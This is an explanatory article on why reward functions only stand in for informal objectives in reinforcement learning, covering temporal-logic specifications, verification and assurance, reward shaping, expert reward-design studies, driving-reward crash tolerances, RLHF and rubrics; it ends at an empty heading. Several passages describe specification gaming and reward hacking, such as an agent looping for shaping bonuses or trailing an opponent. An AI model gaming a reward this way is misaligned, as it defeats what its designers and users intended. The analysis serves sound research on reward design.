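# Reward functions as stand-ins for informal objectives in reinforcement learning, and the assurance lost when the true objective is never formally specified

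## Objectives, rewards and specifications

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total reward over time. Engineers have applied the method to board games, robot arms, energy storage and driving. The people who start such a project usually have an aim in ordinary words, such as "get the parcels delivered and don't hurt anybody". Someone on the team then writes a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each possible event, and training uses this function rather than the original words.

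When a reward function stands in for an informal objective, engineers can measure how much reward a trained agent collects, often very precisely, but this does not establish whether the agent does what people wanted. If nobody has specified the objective exactly, there is no exact standard to measure the agent against.

### The decision problem

The standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a starting state s₀, and a function P(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the state contains everything about the past that matters for the future, so the probabilities for the next step depend only on the current state and action. For a delivery robot, the state might include its position, its battery charge and whether the parcel is still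 on board. If the state omitted the battery charge, the model would no longer be Markov, because two robots in the same state could have different probabilities for the next step.

In reinforcement learning the agent usually starts without knowing P. It learns what its actions do by taking them, in a simulator or in the real world.

A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions. For each state it gives the probability of taking each available action. A policy at work in an MDP produces a run (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on), and a different run the next time if chance plays any part. A reward function R(s, a, s′) attaches a number to every transition, and the return is the total of those numbers along one run:

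r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. When γ is below 1, later rewards count for less, which keeps the total finite even if the run never ends. For example, a reward of 1 on every step forever has a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ), or 10 if γ = 0.9. When γ is 1, the return is the plain sum of the rewards, which suits tasks that end.

Because runs vary, the score of a policy π is its expected return, J(π), which is the mean return over all the runs π could produce, each weighted by its probability. Training is a search for a policy whose J(π) is as high as possible.

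### A robot, a parcel and a zone

Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel across a warehouse without entering a zone where people work. Its designer gives it a reward of 20 for delivery, −1 for each step and −10 for entering the zone, with no discounting. In the first floor plan, layout A, the robot has two sensible routes. The long route takes 12 steps and avoids the zone, so its return is 20 − 12 = 8. The short route takes 4 steps but crosses the zone, so its return is 20 − 4 − 10 = 6. Standing still is worse than either because the step penalties add up without limit. The best policy takes the long route, as the designer hoped.

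The margin is only 2 points, and it depends on every number in the reward, including the discount factor γ. If the short cut enters the zone on its second step and γ is 0.99, the long way still wins, by about 6.5 to 5.6. At γ = 0.9, a bonus of 20 on the twelfth step is worth only about 6.3. The long way then scores roughly −0.9 and the short cut roughly 2.1, so the best route now goes through the people, although the warehouse and the point values have not changed. A different floor plan can also reverse the ranking without any change to the reward.

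### Informal objective, formal specification, reward

Writing about AI often runs together three things that the warehouse example keeps apart.

The informal objective is what designers and users want, whether or not they have put it into words. In parcel delivery, for example, parcels should arrive and nobody should get hurt. Presumably nobody should have to jump out of the way either, and the parcels should not arrive crushed. The list has no obvious end, and a shift manager could add more items. Theorists sometimes need to treat the standard by which people would finally judge the behaviour as a mathematical object. They call it the true objective and write it R* or J* to distinguish it from the reward in use. In most projects, nobody has this function.

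The agent trains on the reward function, which is usually called a surrogate reward or proxy reward because it stands in for the true objective. Besides recording preferences, the reward values must lead a learning algorithm to good behaviour in a reasonable time, and designers may add bonuses for partial progress purely for that purpose (reward shaping). The reward is therefore exact, but it should not be read as an exact statement of what its designer finds acceptable. The −10 penalty for the zone trains the robot to walk among the workers if doing so saves eleven steps, although the designer did not mean that this trade-off is acceptable.

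A formal specification states, with exact mathematical meaning, which behaviours are acceptable or which are better than others, so that somebody can check a policy against it. A reward function could serve as one if its designers were willing to declare that "better" means "higher J(π)" and to accept the consequences, including the walk through the zone. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) treats rewards and logical requirements as members of one family. It defines a learning task as an MDP together with a specification, which is anything that gives every policy a value. Under a reward function, a policy's value is its expected return. Under a logical specification, it is the probability that a run of the policy satisfies the requirement.

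The vocabulary in this area is unsettled. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that people also use "specification" for other parts of designing and training a model. According to Analytics India Magazine, researchers at the AI laboratory DeepMind divided the term in 2018 into the ideal specification (the wishes), the design specification (the blueprint that engineers build from) and the revealed specification (the behaviour that results). The ideal specification corresponds to the informal objective, and in reinforcement learning the design specification is mostly the reward. The scheme has no separate category for a statement written so that a system can be checked against it.

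*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses the term for behaviour that meets the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, such as a student copying a classmate's homework to get good marks. The flawed specification is typically a reward or something like it. A near-synonym is reward hacking, which means gaining proxy reward through behaviour that does worse on the true objective.

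### "Always" and "eventually"

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which computer scientists have used since the late 1970s to specify and verify software, is a common formal language for requirements on behaviour over time. Its formulas are built from atomic propositions, which are yes-or-no facts about a state, such as "the robot is in the zone". A labelling function lists which of these facts hold in each state of the MDP. It therefore turns a run of states into a sequence of labels, and a formula is either true or false of the whole sequence.

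The robot needs two operators. "Always", written G (for "globally") or □, requires a statement to hold now and at every later step. "Eventually", written F (for "finally") or ◇, requires it to hold now or at some later step. With ¬ for "not" and ∧ for "and", the robot's aim becomes

G ¬zone ∧ F delivered

or, in words, always not in the zone, and eventually delivered. The long way satisfies the formula. The short cut fails it at the moment the robot crosses the line, and no later delivery can repair that. A robot that stands still for ever satisfies the first half perfectly and fails the second. LTL describes infinite runs, so for a task that ends, one treats the final state as repeating for ever.

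*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) translates some textbook control problems into LTL. Balancing a pole on a moving cart becomes G up, and getting a car to the top of a hill becomes F goal. The operators can also be nested. Swinging a pendulum upright and holding it there becomes F G up, meaning that from some moment on the pendulum stays up. G F means that something happens infinitely often. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) uses G F for an office robot that must visit two offices infinitely often. The robot must also stay out of the conference room while the room is busy, and visit the break room at least once.

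One step in the zone shows that a run violates G ¬zone ("always avoid the zone"), but no finite part of an infinite run can show that the run satisfies it. For F delivered ("eventually deliver"), one delivery shows that the run satisfies the formula, but a robot that has not delivered after a thousand steps might still do so. Yang and colleagues use the standard names for these classes of formula, "safety" for the first and "guarantee" for the second. The name "guarantee" does not imply that any actual robot will satisfy the formula.

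The formula and the reward each omit part of the aim. The formula sets no deadline, so a delivery next month satisfies it. The reward deducts a point per step, which discourages delay, but it only penalises entering the forbidden zone and doesn't rule it out. Two robots can therefore have the same expected return but different probabilities of satisfying the formula. A robot that takes the long way on nine runs out of ten and the short cut on the tenth has an expected return of 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 6 = 7.8 and satisfies the formula with probability 0.9. A robot that never enters the zone but wastes one step on one run in five has an expected return of 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 7 = 7.8 and satisfies the formula with probability 1. Someone who sees only the average returns cannot tell which robot sometimes enters the zone and endangers the people there.

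Engineers can also turn a formal specification into a training signal. Even if they train on a different reward, they can still check the result against the specification.

### Verification, validation and assurance

Verification is confirmation, through objective evidence, that a system fulfils its specified requirements, according to the *verification* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Validation concerns the needs behind the written requirements, and one definition in NIST's *validation* entry refers to "a stakeholder's true needs and expectations". In the Systems Engineering Body of Knowledge (SEBoK), verification shows that "the system was built right" (*Verification (glossary)*) and validation that "the right system was built" (*Validation (glossary)*). Where the requirement is a formula, the critical part of validation is checking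 that the formula captures what people wanted.

For the robot, verification means determining whether, or with what probability, a given policy's runs satisfy G ¬zone ∧ F delivered. Validation means checking that formula against what the managers wanted and the actual warehouse. The managers may have wanted the robot never to enter the zone, or only to stay out while somebody is there, as with the office robot and its conference room. The "zone" in the software may also not match the painted lines on the floor. A proof about the policy can't settle either question.

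Some forms of verification give stronger assurance than others. Model checking, a classical technique, explores every possible execution of a model of the system and either confirms that the specification always holds or returns an execution that violates it. Falsification only searches for a violation. It is a good way to find bugs, but as Manganaris and colleagues point out, failing to find a violation does not guarantee that the system is correct.

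ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft technical specification on testing AI systems, lists the steps of formal methods in order: define formal specifications, build an abstract model of the system, run verification tools on it, then keep monitoring the system in real conditions. According to the draft, formal verification of deep neural networks, the usual form of a learned policy, is NP-hard, so no known method handles every case efficiently, and the tools that scale to larger networks are less precise. The order of the steps matters more here than this difficulty, because a project without a formal specification cannot complete the first step, however much computing power it has for the third.

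Assurance is the broader notion and the one that bears on a decision to deploy. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), an international vocabulary standard, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim has come true or will. It defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about an "unambiguously defined property", with limits on the uncertainty, on how long the claim applies and under what conditions. "The robot is safe" is not a claim in this sense, but engineers could claim that over the next year, in this warehouse and with at most ten people on a shift, the robot will enter the zone on fewer than one run in 100,000. They can then gather evidence from tests, simulations, inspections and audits, and set out an argument, which outsiders can examine, that the evidence supports the claim.

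Under this definition, a property must be stated precisely before anyone can have assurance about it. Temporal logic is one way to do this, but a careful sentence in plain English, with a fixed rule for when the robot counts as inside the zone, may be enough for a claim about testing. The informal objective is not precise enough as it stands, and a high return does not provide assurance about it. The claim "This policy averages 7.8 in simulation" is precise and well supported, but it is about the reward rather than the informal objective.

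### The specification that nobody writes

Standard practice in reinforcement learning is to write a reward function and no specification. Yang and colleagues call the reward function the "de facto standard" for describing behaviour in the field, and explain its position by pointing to algorithms proven to learn, with high probability, a policy close to the best achievable discounted return. These proofs cover only the return on the written reward, not whether that reward matches the aim. Alur and colleagues consider it a key shortcoming that users must encode what they want by hand as rewards on individual transitions, when a logical specification would let someone check the finished policy independently. Manganaris and colleagues write that reward functions come without guarantees and can lead to unsafe or misaligned behaviour, at a time when learned policies are moving into homes, cars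 and hospitals and becoming harder to analyse as they grow more capable.

In the warehouse, the designer can show that the trained robot scores 8 in layout A and that no available route scores higher under the reward values 20, −1 and −10. But if a safety inspector asks whether the robot will stay away from the workers after the shelves move, the designer has no written requirement to test the policy against, because everyone took "always not in the zone" for granted.

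## Why designers use surrogate rewards and how they write them

The designer of the warehouse robot could have dropped the 20, the −1 and the −10 and rewarded only the outcome, with 1 if the parcel arrives and nobody gets hurt and 0 otherwise. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, whose textbook is the usual introduction to reinforcement learning, similarly advise designers to reward what they want achieved and leave the method to the agent. Designers seldom take this advice. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) points out that Sutton and Barto depart from it themselves when they add an exploration bonus to the reward of one of their example agents.

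### The trouble with paying for the real aim

Researchers call a reward sparse when it arrives only on success or failure. Suppose a robot must make twelve correct moves in a row, choosing from four directions each time. An untrained robot, which moves more or less at random, will do this about once in 17 million attempts. It will sometimes reach the delivery bay by a longer path, but most early runs still return 0, so the learning algorithm receives the same reward for a near miss as for a run spent spinning in a corner.

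For Dota, a five-against-five video game, OpenAI used a reward that was a weighted sum of signals from the game, chosen by Dota experts on the project. When the team rewarded only wins and losses, training ran about ten times slower and stalled partway, according to Mathewson (2024), in *The Reward Problem*. Sparse rewards sometimes suffice. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, trained on +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else, though it also had a search procedure. Even then, its designers had to choose a rule set that a computer can score, because Go's rule sets give different winners in rare cases.

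Long tasks make the problem worse. A drive may last an hour, and most of its value lies in arriving, so a reward at the end gives little indication of which steering and braking decisions earned it. Standard algorithms also need a number after every step, whereas people mostly judge whole runs ("that was a good delivery"), so somebody has to turn that judgement into rewards for individual steps.

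During training, nobody can measure some of the things people care about. A simulated warehouse, for example, has no workers to report being startled. The test problems in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) include insulin dosing and pandemic lockdown rules. Nobody can try out thousands of half-trained policies on real patients or cities to learn which results people prefer.

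The objective also has too many parts for better sensors alone to solve the problem. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) lists progress, journey time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on everyone outside the car, including through pollution and climate change. Stakeholders include passengers, manufacturers, regulators, cyclists and residents, and the weight each deserves may vary by region. Training requires combining all of this into a single number. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024) attributes the difficulty of specifying rewards to much the same mixture of sequential tasks, sparse signals and objectives with many parts.

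### Shaping with a potential

Reward shaping, which adds bonuses for partial progress, gets round the sparseness, but an agent may learn to collect the bonuses without reaching the goal. In a 1998 case, researchers rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect the bonus indefinitely. The warehouse robot would do something similar if its designer gave it +3 for every step towards the delivery bay and nothing for a step away. One step back and one step forward would bring a bonus of 3 and step penalties of 2, a net gain of 1, so the robot could accumulate unlimited reward by stepping back and forth.

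Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced well-known bugs of this kind to the form of the bonus, and in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* they proved which form is safe. The designer first chooses a potential Φ, a function that gives every state a number, higher for more promising states. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is then

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Moving to a better state earns a bonus, and moving back takes it away again, apart from the effect of discounting. Along a run, the discounted bonuses add up to

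[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + …

When the discounted shaping rewards are summed over T steps, every potential except the first and last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the total reduces to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If designers set the potential of every terminal state to 0, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) requires for tasks that end, the total is −Φ(s₀). The total is the same on an endless run, provided γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, because the first term shrinks to 0. In both cases, shaping adds the same amount to every policy's return from a given start state, so it cannot change which policy is best.

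Shaping also leaves the best action in each state unchanged. If Q*(s, a) is the best expected return available after taking action a in state s, shaping lowers it by Φ(s) for every action. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects a common overstatement by noting that single steps around a loop can still earn positive bonuses, although no policy can raise its total by looping.

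For the robot in layout A, with no discounting, let Φ be minus the number of steps to the bay, ignoring the zone, so that it is −4 at the start and 0 at the bay. The short cut takes four steps nearer the bay, and the long way takes eight nearer and four away, so each earns +4. The returns rise from 8 and 6 to 12 and 10, the margin is still 2, and the robot now gets a useful signal on its first move.

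The theorem's converse also holds. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is safe, as is adding a constant in suitable settings, but any other change that lacks this form can make the wrong policy optimal in some MDP. The designer would have to know more about the MDP to rule this out. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) proves that shaping is guaranteed to preserve the ranking of runs only if they share the same distribution of starting states.

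None of this guarantees that the agent learns well. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a shaped agent makes the same updates as an unshaped one whose initial Q estimates are set from Φ. Shaping of this kind is in effect a first guess, which can mislead the agent. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026), an agent crosses a grid with lava in it, and Φ is minus the remaining straight-line distance, scaled so that the start has −1. Halfway across, the best step forward earns a bonus of at most 0.12. A step into the lava, the worst move, earns 0.5 because death ends the run and a terminal state must have potential 0. Over a whole run, the discounted bonuses total exactly 1 whether the agent dies or arrives, so only the task reward separates the two outcomes and the optimal policy still avoids the lava.

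The theorem compares training on R + F with training on R, so it assumes someone has already written down an R they trust. If R mistakenly puts only 10 points on walking among the workers, shaping with any potential preserves that mistake. The theorem is about speeding up training on a given reward and does not address whether that reward matches the true objective R*.

Designers often don't address whether shaping a reward changes the best policy. Of the 19 papers on autonomous driving that Knox and colleagues reviewed, at least 13 shaped their rewards, with bonuses or penalties for behavior such as staying near the middle of the lane, not changing lanes or steering straight. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages a driver from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. None of the eight papers that the reviewers examined closely separated the shaping from the true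 reward or discussed whether it changed the best policy. Rewards written by language models raise the same issue. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) states that its generated rewards are not guaranteed to preserve the best policy, and warns that giving bonuses on every step can let an agent earn more reward by delaying the end of the task.

### Thirty experts and a small grid

Booth and colleagues asked 24 expert practitioners how they had designed their most recent reward function, and 92% reported using trial and error. To study how well people write rewards this way, they then watched 30 people do it. These participants came from four American research universities. Most were doctoral students, and all had studied reinforcement learning in depth or used it in research.

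The task was Hungry Thirsty, a game on a grid of 6 × 6 squares for the first 12 participants and 4 × 4 for the rest. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and on each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. The aim is to spend as many of the 200 steps as possible not hungry. Participants had an hour to choose an algorithm, its settings and a reward consisting of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They knew the true metric, and a reward of 1 for every step without hunger would have worked with any of the available algorithms, but 97% of participants shaped the reward.

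The researchers computed the best policy for each submitted reward and compared its score on the true metric with that of the best policy for the simple reward. With food and water in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 rewards passed. With food and water in opposite corners, only 14 did, so 53% of the experts submitted a reward that failed to encode the task in at least one layout. Counting one bad layout as failure is strict, but the participants knew that the layouts varied, and a real warehouse varies much more than this grid.

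The participants' comments as they worked show the cause. Most (83%) ranked the four conditions by how good each seemed and turned the ranking into numbers. One participant gave 1.0 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for thirsty but not hungry, and −1.0 for both. These numbers rank the states sensibly, but the agent maximises the sum of rewards, and the best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink for ever.

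In the widest 4 × 4 layout, where food and water are nine steps apart, a rough calculation shows that the agent earns more by drinking continuously than by making trips for food. Drinking continuously earns 0.3 a step. On a lucky trip, the agent walks nine steps at 0.3, eats for about ten steps at 1.0 until it gets thirsty, and walks back for nine steps at −1.0. That comes to about 3.7 points over 28 steps, or 0.13 a step, and on most trips the agent gets thirsty before it reaches the food. Only 30% of the experts mentioned reward accumulation.

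The second finding concerns overfitting, meaning tuning a reward so closely to one learning set-up that it does badly in others. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and whose final one worked in the easy layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. One of them tried a reward that scored about 138,000 over training with one of these algorithms, then submitted another that scored about 1,000 with the same algorithm. In a separate experiment without participants, the researchers ranked 5,196 rewards by the results they produced at γ = 0.99 and again at γ = 0.8. The two rankings were nearly unrelated, with a Kendall's tau of 0.07 (1 means complete agreement, 0 no relation and −1 a complete reversal).

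Hungry Thirsty is one small game and an hour is a short time, but the experts had an exact true metric, which most real projects lack.

### How many crashes a reward allows

Knox and colleagues looked for the same kind of fault in published work. They reconstructed the full reward for ten of the 19 driving papers, mostly by writing to the authors. For nine of these, they could calculate the returns of two imaginary trips, one in which the car drives well but crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it stays parked. Seven of the nine rewards gave the crash the higher return. The mechanism is the same as in Hungry Thirsty. Knox gives a simple example in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, where a car that earns +1 for each of four stretches of progress and −1 for the crash gets a return of +3, while a parked car gets 0.

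The other two rewards passed that test, so the reviewers tried a finer one. Take three outcomes that everybody ranks the same way: a successful trip, staying parked, and a crash. For some probability p of success, setting off has the same expected return as staying parked. This is the indifference point, and it reveals how much risk the reward permits. Suppose a success earns +100, staying parked earns 0, a crash costs C, and every trip is 10 km long. At the indifference point

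100p − C(1 − p) = 0, and so p/(1 − p) = C/100

The ratio p/(1 − p) is the number of successful trips per crash. Each success covers 10 km and the crashed trip covers half of that, so the distance driven per crash is

(C/100 + 0.5) × 10 km

With a crash penalty of C = 100, which looks like a balanced reward, the break-even distance between crashes is 15 km, so a policy that crashes every 16 km scores better than leaving the car parked. Setting C to 1,000 raises that distance to 105 km. To require a million kilometres between crashes, the designer has to set C to about 10 million, or 100,000 times the reward for arriving.

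None of the nine rewards required safer driving than that of a drunk American 16- or 17-year-old. The reviewers estimated that driver's crash rate by multiplying the rate for the age group by 37. Even under the strictest reward, a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager would have been acceptable. The reviewers note that the comparison is unfair to one of the nine, which was for a racing video game.

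Designers choose small collision penalties because, with a penalty of 10 million, an agent that still drives badly correctly learns not to drive at all and never improves. Knox and colleagues answer that the true reward should stay fixed at the risk people accept, while a temporary shaping term starts the collision penalty low and raises it as the driving improves. Training code can also shrink a large penalty before it reaches the agent. Some code clips rewards to a fixed range, such as −1 to 1, so a crash at −1,000,000 becomes −1, the same size as an arrival reward of +1.

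### Scoring the reward before training on it

Both studies are dated, and neither measures what designers do today. The nine driving rewards are from 2017 to 2020. Much of the research since then has been on ways to detect bad rewards before training.

Muslimani and colleagues proposed the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in 2025. It compares a person's ranking of runs, or of gambles over runs, with the ranking of the same items by expected return under the reward, using Kendall's tau with an adjustment for ties. In their example, a successful drive returns 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it ranks above staying parked, though a person would presumably rather stay parked. The three outcomes and the gamble form six pairs. The two rankings agree on five and disagree on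 one, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

The coefficient counts every pair equally, even though the one wrong pair in this example decides whether a dangerous car goes on the road. Mixing up two harmless drives could produce the same score of 0.67. The score also depends on which runs people compare, since a fault that appears only in situations nobody ranked doesn't affect it.

In one study, 11 practitioners chose between two candidate rewards for Hungry Thirsty. They picked the one that trained the better agent 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% of the time with it. The "expert" ranking behind the coefficient came from the game's known metric, so the study shows that the coefficient helps when the preferences behind it are right. A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), asked 11 practitioners to tune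 the eight weights of the reward in Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing. Agents trained on the rewards of the six who saw the coefficient touched down on the pad in 63% of runs, against 20% for the other five. Because the groups were small and results varied widely within them, the size of the gap is very uncertain, though its direction is plausible. Tuning was tedious either way, averaging 44 adjustments with the coefficient and 50 without.

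Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the same coefficient to grade rewards written by a language model. Even with an extremely detailed description of the intended reward, the model often wrote one that was no better aligned than what it wrote with no description. In their own method, language models propose a few measurable features, such as the share of a population in critical condition and the strictness of a lockdown. The method then generates pairs of outcomes described by those features, collects judgments of which outcome in each pair is better, and fits the features' weights to the judgments. This method did far better without running a policy in the environment. But the judgments came from a hidden reward function or another language model, so the study does not show how well the method works with people, who disagree with each other and change their minds.

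### Tests in place of weights

*Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (Yu, Wu and Ke, 2026) describes another recent approach, which avoids hand-picked weights. The designer writes two kinds of test on whole runs. Pass-fail tests define success, and indicative tests return a number, such as average speed, that guides the agent toward it. To compare two runs, the algorithm checks which passed more of the pass-fail tests. If they tie, it compares results on the individual tests, from hardest to easiest, and only then the indicative numbers. From many such comparisons it learns a return for whole runs and divides it into a reward for each step.

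For a simulated two-legged walker that has to run, the designers asked for an upright torso, enough standing height and a certain speed. The policy trained on the benchmark's usual reward kept its torso upright but stood too low. The test-driven policy ran as fast and met both posture requirements, though it held them less steadily. Across the simulated robots, the test-driven method matched or beat the handwritten rewards with one learning algorithm but fell well short of them on some tasks with another.

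The agent here still trains on a surrogate reward, a learned one, but the designer now writes something closer to a specification. A person can check whether the finished policy keeps the torso above 1.2, but not whether it satisfies a weight of 3 on standing and 1 on uprightness. The tests cover only what the designers thought to test, and in these experiments the designers built them from parts of the benchmark's own reward.

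### Reward models, unit tests and rubrics

The same substitution happens when companies train language models with reinforcement learning. The state is the conversation so far and the action is a response. Knox's lecture slides list the reward in this setting as three question marks. Nobody has a formula for a helpful, accurate and harmless answer, and nobody can wait to see how millions of practice answers would affect users, but the training algorithm needs a number for each answer.

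One solution is to learn the number from people's choices, an approach known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators see two outputs and pick the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, usually a neural network, on the assumption that the higher-scoring output wins more often. In the standard Bradley–Terry form, the probability that a person prefers output 1 to output 2 is

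exp(G₁) / (exp(G₁) + exp(G₂))

where G₁ and G₂ are the model's scores. A lead of 2 points means an 88% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 0 means 50%. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible, and the policy then trains on the scores. The original aim has passed through two substitutions by then. The annotators' choices stand in for what users need, and the network stands in for the choices, including on outputs unlike any that an annotator ever saw.

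Muslimani and colleagues instead fit the model by scoring it on whether it ranks pairs correctly. They prove that if the labels are noise-free and the model class contains a reward function that agrees with every recorded preference, the best solutions are exactly the reward functions that do so. This is a strong property, but it doesn't extend to comparisons outside the recorded data.

For code, developers can use unit tests, small programs that run the generated code on fixed inputs and check the outputs. The reward might be 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. This is about as exact as a surrogate gets, because passing doesn't depend on anyone's judgment. But if a sorting function passes tests on a dozen lists, the tests show only that it sorts those lists correctly. The user wanted a function that sorts any list, and perhaps one that a colleague could read.

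Rubrics extend the idea to answers that no program can check. Somebody writes a list of criteria with points attached, and a language model grades each answer against it. Suppose a rubric for medical questions gives 5 points for naming the likely cause, 3 for advising a check-up and 2 for plain language, and takes off 4 for a wrong dose. An answer that meets all three criteria but gives a wrong dose scores 10 − 4 = 6. A cautious answer that only recommends a check-up, in plain language, scores 3 + 2 = 5. Training would favour the answer with the wrong dose, just as it pushes the warehouse robot through the zone when the detour gets long enough. The indifference-point test works on rubrics too, but it catches only errors in the points, not the grader's mistakes in reading an answer.

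### The case for trial and error

Reward design can succeed despite its record of failures. Sony's racing agents for Gran Turismo, a driving simulator, beat champion human players with a reward that its designers revised repeatedly. Mathewson recounts that an agent rewarded only for progress round the track learned to sit behind a fast opponent, where it could collect reward without risking a collision. The team added a bonus for overtaking, and the agents began to overtake. The designers didn't have to get the reward right the first time, because people were watching the races and could see who won.

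On this view, a reward only has to be useful. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), from researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program, at Anthropic and at the University of Edinburgh, formalizes the designer's task as finding the reward whose trained policy gets the highest expected score on a separate measure F, the benchmark score. A reward that badly misstates the aim is fine if the policy it produces does well on F. Language models now do much of this search. In one round on a task where a robot arm presses a button, a model wrote eight reward functions, and the software trained a policy on each. The best policy succeeded 89% of the time and the worst never did. The system kept the best reward and asked the model to improve it, so the seven weaker ones did no harm. Rewards found this way typically far outperform human-written ones.

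Critics of trial-and-error reward design still accept much of the practice. Knox and colleagues consider it legitimate for designing a shaping term, which is part of the solution rather than the task definition, and when watching an agent changes the designer's mind about what the task is. Booth and colleagues recommend writing two rewards, one to define the true problem and the other as a setting that helps the algorithm learn. Designers can then tune the second freely and judge the results by the first.

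So the defence is sound where people trust a separate measure, and it is only as good as that measure. In Go or Dota, the rules of the game supply one. In assistive robotics, the available measures are less reliable. Two of the benchmark's authors watched videos of trained policies and rated how fully each had completed its task. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark score on simple manipulation tasks, but only 0.36 on tasks that assist a patient. One policy that scored well at scratching a patient's itch pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The warehouse designer has even less to go on, with only a personal impression of the simulated runs they had time to watch.

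## What cannot be shown when the objective is not written down

Suppose the warehouse designer has finished tuning and asks the safety inspector for permission to put the robot to work. The designer has to defend the claim that this robot will do what people want in this warehouse. Training results support the claim only as part of an argument with three links:

- The reward link: a policy that scores well on the written reward also does well on the true objective.
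- The optimisation link: the trained policy scores close to the best that any policy could score on that reward.
- The deployment link: the real warehouse behaves like the environment in which the robot trained.

The claim needs all of them, but the guarantees that come with learning algorithms concern only the optimisation link.

### Probably approximately correct

The standard guarantee for a learning algorithm is that its result is "probably approximately correct", or PAC. For a chosen accuracy η and failure probability δ, the algorithm samples transitions from the MDP and, with probability at least 1 − δ ("probably"), returns a policy whose value is within η of the best possible ("approximately correct"). It needs both allowances because it learns from a finite sample, which may happen to contain few of the transitions that matter. With η = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, at least 99 training runs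 in 100, on average, would give the robot a policy within 0.1 points of the best return.

Yang and colleagues also require that the number of samples grow at most polynomially with the number of states, the number of actions, 1/η and 1/δ. Alur and colleagues use a version that limits how many times the algorithm may propose a policy that misses the target.

The guarantee covers only the written objective in the MDP that supplied the samples, so it would hold equally well for a reward with a misplaced minus sign. It also assumes finitely many states and actions, so a neural network that steers from camera images usually has no such proof. Its designers rely on a learning curve that has levelled off, which is weaker evidence that the policy optimises the written reward. Replacing the reward with a logical formula does not make optimisation easier to guarantee. Yang and colleagues prove that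 no algorithm can give a PAC guarantee for requirements over an unlimited future, such as "always avoid the zone", unless it has more knowledge of the environment.

### A bound that needs the missing function

If the written reward R were only slightly different from the true reward R*, the reward link would hold approximately, and a short calculation shows how well. Suppose that R and R* differ by at most ε on every transition. The discounted totals along any run then differ by at most

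ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ)

so for every policy the expected returns J and J* also differ by at most ε/(1 − γ). Let π be the best policy for R and π* the best policy for R*. Then

J*(π*) ≤ J(π*) + ε/(1 − γ) ≤ J(π) + ε/(1 − γ) ≤ J*(π) + 2ε/(1 − γ)

The middle step holds because no policy has a higher return on R than π. Each outer step switches between the two rewards, which changes the return by at most ε/(1 − γ). The return of π on the true objective is therefore at most 2ε/(1 − γ) below the best possible. If training finds a policy whose return on R is only within η of the best, this gap grows by at most η.

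If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the highest possible return is 100. With ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 2 × 0.01/0.01 = 2 points, which many people would accept.

But ε is the largest gap between R and R*, and nobody can measure it when R* has never been written down. A designer could ask people to score a thousand transitions and compare their scores with R. That would estimate the typical gap on those transitions, but the bound needs the largest gap anywhere, including on events nobody thought of. A single neglected event can make the bound too loose to rule anything out. If the true reward for entering the zone is −1,000 and the written one is −10, then ε is at least 990, and at γ = 0.99 the bound permits a loss of 198,000 points.

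A large ε doesn't prove that the reward is bad, either. Doubling every reward or adding potential-based shaping can change individual rewards greatly without changing the best policy.

### The shelves move

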